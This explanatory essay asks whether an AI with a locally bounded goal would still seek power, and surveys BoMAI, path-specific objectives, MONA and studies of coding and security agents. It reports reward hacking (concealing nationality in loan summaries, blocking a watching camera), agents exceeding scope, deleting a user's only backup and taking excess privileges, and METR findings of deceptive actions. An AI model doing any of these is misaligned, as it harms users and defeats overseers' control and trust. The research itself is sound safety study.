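*A world in which the alignment problem seems lower-stakes*, by Turner, who was also first author on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, describes a universe in which everything outside the AI's region is useless to it. People live in the left half of this universe. By a single act of magic, they place an AI in the right half with a utility function of their choosing. From then on, neither half can affect the other, and neither side learns what happened in the other half until the end of time. The people's utility function and the AI's each add up separate scores for the two halves.

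The left half adds the same amount to the AI's expected utility whatever the AI does, so it doesn't affect which plan is best. If the AI judges its actions by what they cause, it has no reason to kill the people or seek power over them, even if they made a terrible mistake in its utility function. Turner concluded that the danger from power-seeking depends on the structure of the AI's environment as well as on its goal.

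A commenter objected that the AI would still have reasons to protect itself, improve its thinking and acquire resources. This is true but consistent with Turner's argument, because the AI does all these things in its own half, where nobody lives. Turner also noted that people might still suffer. The AI could use its computers to simulate and torture them. Under a decision theory that looks beyond causal effects, it might also commit to lowering human utility unless it got what it wanted.

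The garden AI is indifferent to everything beyond the wall, so it would be harmless with less separation than this, depending on which direction of influence is blocked.

| Can the AI affect the outside? | Can the outside affect the garden? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The AI uses whatever helps, such as the stream |
| Yes | No | The AI has no use for the outside but may damage it by accident |
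| No | Yes | People outside are safe from the AI, though frost can still kill the roses |
| No | No | Turner's split world |

The proposal made in the pub works in every row except the first. In those other rows, an AI that doesn't care about the outside won't exploit it, because doing so wouldn't help it achieve its goals. A real garden belongs in the first row, because it constantly exchanges air, water and visitors with its surroundings.

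Turner was not proposing the split world. Complete separation would also make an AI hard to improve because, as one commenter observed, people could not correct it with feedback on its behaviour. Another suggested giving the AI somewhere smaller than half the universe, such as the Moon or an asteroid, and releasing a design on Earth once it was known to work. A sceptic replied that an AI that was harmless in an empty, unobserved place might still do harm on Earth, where circumstances are so different.

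### Goals that end when the door opens

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to achieve a temporary separation with a locked room. Their design is a reinforcement learner, an AI that learns to choose actions that bring it reward. They called it BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Its work comes in episodes with a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends first, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any steps that remain. The incentive argument has four steps:

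1. BoMAI chooses its actions in each episode to maximise reward in that episode only.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has already received all its rewards for the episode.
4. Affecting the outside world in any particular way therefore cannot raise the reward it is trying to maximise.

A garden AI with a one-hour deadline could still use the world outside the garden within that hour. BoMAI's advice may also change the outside world, but only after the episode ends, when the change can no longer help BoMAI. It therefore belongs in the second row of the table.

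The argument describes the actual room, but BoMAI acts on beliefs it has to learn from experience. That experience might fit two models of the world equally well, one in which its reward is the number the operator gives and another in which its reward is the number the computer's memory ends up storing. Events after the door opens could alter the stored number, so BoMAI would have a reason to care about the outside if it adopted the second model. Cohen and colleagues concluded that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects does not show that an agent will behave well.

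BoMAI deals with this by favouring models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. If a model needs $\ell$ cells of memory, its initial weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Ten extra cells reduce the weight about a thousandfold with $\beta = 0.5$, and by a factor of $10^{20}$ with $\beta = 0.01$. A model that also tracks the outside during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

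Call a model benign if it never makes the rewards of an episode depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode have caused. Let $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ be the model that BoMAI uses in episode $i$. Then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big[\text{from some episode onwards, every } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\big] = 1$$

The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, and that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the true one. To support the second assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at the better half of the entries on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard and found that memory use increased with the size of the environment. This is modest evidence, which they acknowledged by calling it a proof of concept.

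They also proved that BoMAI would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over some episodes while it is learning. But nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The safety result also concerns only the long run. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), has only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious.

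The operator carries BoMAI's answers out of the room, and BoMAI is rewarded for answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues did not consider this kind of deception dangerous. They expected people to learn from faulty answers, for example by asking in a later episode for the best argument against a proposal. But BoMAI is as indifferent to the world outside the room as the garden AI is to the farm. If it recommended a pesticide that convinced the operator but later poisoned the county's bees, the poisoning would not lower its reward.

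### Ignoring one route

Designers can also leave a causal route open and train the AI as if it were closed. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worked out how to do this for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are easy to harm by deliberate action and hard to specify a good reward for. The political beliefs of a recommendation system's users might be an example.

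Let $Z$ be the delicate part. The designers pick a default action $\bar a$ as the baseline and estimate $Z_{\bar a}$, the way $Z$ would have developed if the AI had taken it. They then evaluate any other action $a$ by

$$U(a,\ Z_{\bar a})$$

The AI gets credit for what $a$ achieves, except through changes to $Z$. Unlike with an impact penalty, the AI loses nothing if $Z$ changes, but it has no reason to change $Z$.

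In the main illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent that treats the person's position as $Z$ evaluates its plans as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way.

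If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and his co-authors tested this by having the agent act randomly one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

For the garden AI, $Z$ could be everything beyond the wall, with the rain barrels as the default. When the AI considers diverting the stream, it must assume that the stream still runs past the farm as usual, so the plan is worth no more than 0.90. This is the patchwork formula with $k = 0$, except that the imagined outside continues as normal, including the rain. The AI would also lose its motives to intimidate neighbours, stockpile fuel outside the wall and build distant defences. It would have no reason to order manure either, so the designers might want to exclude the garden centre from $Z$.

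This method protects the outside only if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, a condition Farquhar and colleagues called stability. They compared a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. The farmer's fish are not stable in this sense, because the fertiliser kills them even if the AI isn't trying to harm them.

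An experiment with a simulated recommendation system shows how much this condition matters. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate. Three versions of their method slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing recommendation accuracy, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

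Estimating $Z_{\bar a}$ is also difficult. When an effect takes more than one step, no experiment can measure how much of it came through a particular route, so designers need a good simulation or extra assumptions about causes. A simulation of a few users is easy to build, but one for the garden AI would have to cover the farm, the weather and everyone who might walk past the gate.

### Approval in place of foresight

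Diverting a stream takes planning, since the AI has to dig today for the sake of water tomorrow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed training AIs in a way that gives them no credit for such delayed results. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to maximise its present reward plus the rewards it can expect later. Under MONA, the AI in state $s$ picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

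$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval. The overseer judges in advance how useful the action will be later on.

Suppose the garden's owner is the overseer. An AI trained in the ordinary way learns to dig the channel because the roses do better afterwards. Under MONA, the AI is rewarded only according to the owner's opinion of the channel on the day it digs. An owner who objects to ruining the farm won't approve. But the owner doesn't have to spot the danger, because an owner who doesn't know what the channel is for will see a pointless ditch and won't approve of it either.

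The researchers made this exact with a result about causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if and only if a path runs from its action through that thing to its reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing later. It could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

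They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments on reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take more than one step, where an early action sets up a later reward.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then a program that passes them | Wrote correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed | Earned less measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests |
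| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Slipped nationality into the summary in disguise | Reached about the best score possible without nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera with a box and scored twice | Pushed in one box, as intended |

The first two tasks used a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third took place in a gridworld. In the loan data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the difference between income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though a monitor found almost no mention of it. In one example, the model's summary described an English woman's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh woman with identical figures.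 When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

Whether MONA works depends on how the approval is decided. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model went on to make the decision. The model again made hidden use of nationality, even though it was still optimising only one step at a time. Because the approval now depended on the outcome, the model had the incentive that MONA was supposed to remove. Similarly, if the garden's owner waited to see how the roses did before approving of the channel, the AI would again have a reason to dig it.

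Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that recognises the expected tests and returns stored answers. MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but a model might have acquired bad habits elsewhere. They also could not prove that it rules out every long-range hack, since a short-sighted agent might take the first step of one for other reasons. They thought such an agent much less dangerous than one that searches for long-range hacks.

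Training an AI for approval also makes it less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained for approval would probably never learn such a move, because nobody would have approved of it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA only for systems much more capable than those of 2025, whose reward hacking people could still mostly detect and correct.

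The MONA paper proves that MONA finds the best possible plan if the overseer's approval perfectly reflects the long-term value of each action. In the garden example, an owner who cared only about roses, and who understood exactly what the stream would do for them, would approve of the channel. MONA would therefore protect the farm from an AI with a local goal unless the owner had the same goal.

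## Whether real AI systems fit the argument

Most of the argument about the garden AI depends on premise (5), that the AI is a maximiser. AlephNeil, a player in *The Friendly AI Game*, doubted that anyone could program a particular utility function into a general AI. AlephNeil thought much of intelligence was flexibility, including the ability to step back and reflect on what one is trying to do and why. Programmers could not build this flexibility by hand, so it would have to "grow from within". An agent that had it might also reinterpret any rule its programmers gave it. The garden AI, for example, might start to wonder what counts as flourishing, or whether the wall matters.

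AlephNeil expected the reply that reflection only tests whether smaller goals serve larger ones and never changes the top goal. This seemed to AlephNeil too simple a description of people, whose immediate goals are fairly definite and whose highest goals are vague and easy to reshape. Manfred answered that the human way of thinking might not be the only one, and compared the objection to arguing that intelligence requires biological tissue because people are made of it. He also suggested that a flexible mind could have some inflexible parts.

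Manfred's reply leaves open the possibility of an AI with a fixed utility function, but AlephNeil was closer to how developers now make advanced AI. They train language models without writing a utility function into them. This alone is little reassurance, because an AI that can reinterpret its goal might decide that the farm matters after all, or that the whole county is part of the garden.

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, went further, arguing that disaster scenarios about AIs programmed to be friendly are logically incoherent, and that such an AI would probably notice the contradiction in its design and modify itself to be safe. The garden AI's design has no such contradiction, because its designers gave it a goal that leaves out the farm, so ruining the farm is consistent with everything they asked for.

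### Consistent preferences

An AI can behave like a maximiser even if nobody wrote a utility function into it. The usual argument that capable agents will do so starts with preferences that run in a circle. Suppose an AI prefers roses to lavender, lavender to tulips and tulips to roses, and will give up a litre of water for each swap it likes. It swaps its roses for tulips, the tulips for lavender and the lavender for roses, and ends up with the flowers it started with and three litres less water. No utility function can describe these preferences, because roses would need a higher utility than themselves. Training that rewards good results should tend to remove such wasteful behaviour.

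*Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 23 language models for circles like this by making them choose between pairs of outcomes. The circles were rarer in larger models, and their probability fell below 1 per cent in the largest. A utility function also fitted the larger models' choices better than the smaller models' choices. This is evidence for premise (5), although choosing between descriptions of outcomes is much easier than pursuing an outcome through a long plan.

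Consistency alone doesn't lead to the factory, either. Any behaviour fits some utility function over complete histories, such as one that gives 1 to the history in which the AI does what it actually does and 0 to every other. An AI that lets its roses die rather than touch the farmer's stream could be perfectly maximising a function that gives touching the stream very low utility. The argument requires the AI's choices to follow a utility function that depends only on the garden.

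A utility function can also describe an agent that doesn't always pick the best option. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) considers models that must answer with a single token, which is a word or part of one. The model gives each possible answer $i$ a raw score $v_i$, and then chooses it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

Economists have used the same formula for human choices since the 1970s, with $v_i$ as the utility of option $i$. If the stream scores 1 more than the rain barrels and these are the only options, the model picks the stream 73 per cent of the time. If a plan needs ten such choices in a row and the model can't go back and fix its mistakes, it makes all ten correctly only about 4 per cent of the time. The paper also found a clear distinction between choosing coherently on economic grounds and ignoring features that have no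 economic relevance, whereas a maximiser of a purely economic utility function would do both.

### What training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

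Training could produce a garden AI that searches for whatever plan gives the best roses, and this AI would find the stream. Training could also produce one with a large collection of habits, such as watering the plants when their leaves droop. Both could do equally well in training, but the second would have no reason to dig a channel unless training had given it that habit.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticises the common belief that a model trained to maximise a reward will act to maximise that reward. Developers may specify the wrong reward, and the trained model may not optimise even the one they specified. If so, designers who trained an AI on the garden's condition could not be sure of getting a bounded-area utility function. They might get an AI that values the owner's praise, or roses everywhere. This is not reassuring, according to the paper, because general-purpose agents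 under strong optimisation pressure can be expected to pursue goals that nobody intended.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by doing things that further no goal at all. They usually gave each question to a model at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

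Suppose a flower bed needs 10 litres of water a day. An AI that always gives it 14 litres has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. An AI that gives 6 litres on half the days and 14 on the others has no bias, because it is right on average, but its variance is 16. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first AI, which fails as a maximiser with a wrong goal would, and 1 for the second.

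Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. They concluded that failures of future AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

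This is the best experimental evidence here against premise (5), but error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while a model improves. If a model's squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and its variance falls from 8 to 3, its incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. The researchers also found that combining several attempts made the results more coherent, so developers may be able to build a fairly steady agent from an unsteady model.

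Erratic models can also act like runaway maximisers. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple long-running tasks based on biology and economics, with goals that called for balance or had an upper limit. They reported failures that resembled runaway optimisation, so describing a goal as limited does not guarantee that the model will stay within the limit.

### Agents with narrow tasks

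In several recent experiments, researchers gave agents small jobs and recorded what else the agents did. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four programming products with six underlying models in 500 situations, about 7,500 runs in total. In one situation, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some important passwords. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but three of the four products deleted the backup.

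Telling the agent clearly what it was allowed to do made a large difference. In one comparison, Claude Code exceeded its scope in 0.0 per cent of runs with this statement and 17.1 per cent when the researchers removed only the statement. The software around the model mattered even more. Products that let the model proceed freely had rates between 5.4 and 27.7 per cent, while OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates between 0.2 and 4.5 per cent.

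The main weakness of these figures is that the researchers kept only situations in which a scripted reckless agent did more harm than a scripted cautious one, so agents may do less harm in ordinary work. Deleting a backup also differs from diverting the stream, because it doesn't help the agent finish its task. It is more like carelessness, or a wrong guess about what the user wanted.

Experiments on access are more relevant to the question of resources. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many language-model agents choose tools with more access than a task requires, or switch to them after a temporary failure. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues then tested eight models in 544 scenarios (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). Stating each tool's level of access in its description reduced the rate of excessive choices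 by up to 19.3 percentage points, half the original rate. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect.

An AI that cared only about finishing the task would have no reason to avoid a powerful tool just because of its label. The models' response to the labels suggests that they had also learned some preference for restraint, but it was often weak. In most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed. An added instruction to use the least access necessary worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks completed without a risky tool from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. These tests were simulated and used a few interchangeable tools, so the results may not carry over to more complicated settings.

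Those agents had an acceptable way to succeed, like the garden AI with a good well. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) instead gave eight models 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent could reach the goal only by going outside the stated scope. Agents did so in between 13 and 66 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Automatic checks confirmed some of these violations and an AI judge identified the rest, but an audit found that the judge sometimes flagged runs that had stayed within scope.

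Caldwell and colleagues call their study a pilot and regard these rates as an upper bound for work that has a permitted route, since every task forced a choice between success and obedience. Even so, many agents stopped short of the goal, whereas a maximiser that cared only about the goal would have reached it if it could. Lack of ability explains some of this restraint, but not all. Without limits, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 10 percentage points more of the tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, yet with limits it stayed within scope 35.6 points more often.

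Agents usually keep to their task when they have a reasonable way to complete it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested agents on office tasks, and they made no unauthorised change in about 92 per cent of the runs with clear instructions. Among runs that completed a clearly stated task, 4.1 per cent included an unauthorised change. Rates of unauthorised change ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent across models. The researchers had to decide for themselves what each user had authorised, and each model tried each task only once.

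### The stated task and the rewarded one

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) similarly found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. However, METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. METR's August report with Redwood Research, summarised by Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described agents under test in 2026 that also acted on systems outside their assigned task.

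Such cases show that giving an AI a narrow task does not by itself limit the means it uses. That supports the modest part of ciphergoth's reply, that an AI with local concerns might use things elsewhere. But an agent might go beyond its task to get a higher score, to follow a habit from training or because it misunderstood its instructions. None of these explanations requires a bounded-area utility function, and an agent that goes too far once may still stop well short of consuming the universe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for companies to find out which "motives" lay behind such behaviour and how training produced them.

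Training is a likely place to look, because the behaviour it rewards can be quite different from what the task's stated boundary allows, as happened with the loan model that disguised nationality in the MONA experiments. Similarly, an agent's instructions may forbid using the stream, while its training rewarded healthy roses and only occasionally punished violations.

Suppose each training run earns 1 point if the roses flourish and loses 2 points if the trainers catch the AI using the stream, which happens one time in ten. Using the stream then earns an average of $0.99 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.79$ points. Using the rain barrels earns 0.90, so training favours the barrels and the AI seems obedient. If the barrels are empty and the roses would otherwise die, using the stream still earns 0.79 and leaving it alone earns 0, so training favours the stream.

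In this example, catching one violation in twenty is enough to make the barrels the better choice when they are full, but the trainers have to catch about half when the barrels are empty. Nobody has shown that real training has these proportions, but the pattern would fit agents that behave well on ordinary tasks and worse on tasks with no permitted solution.
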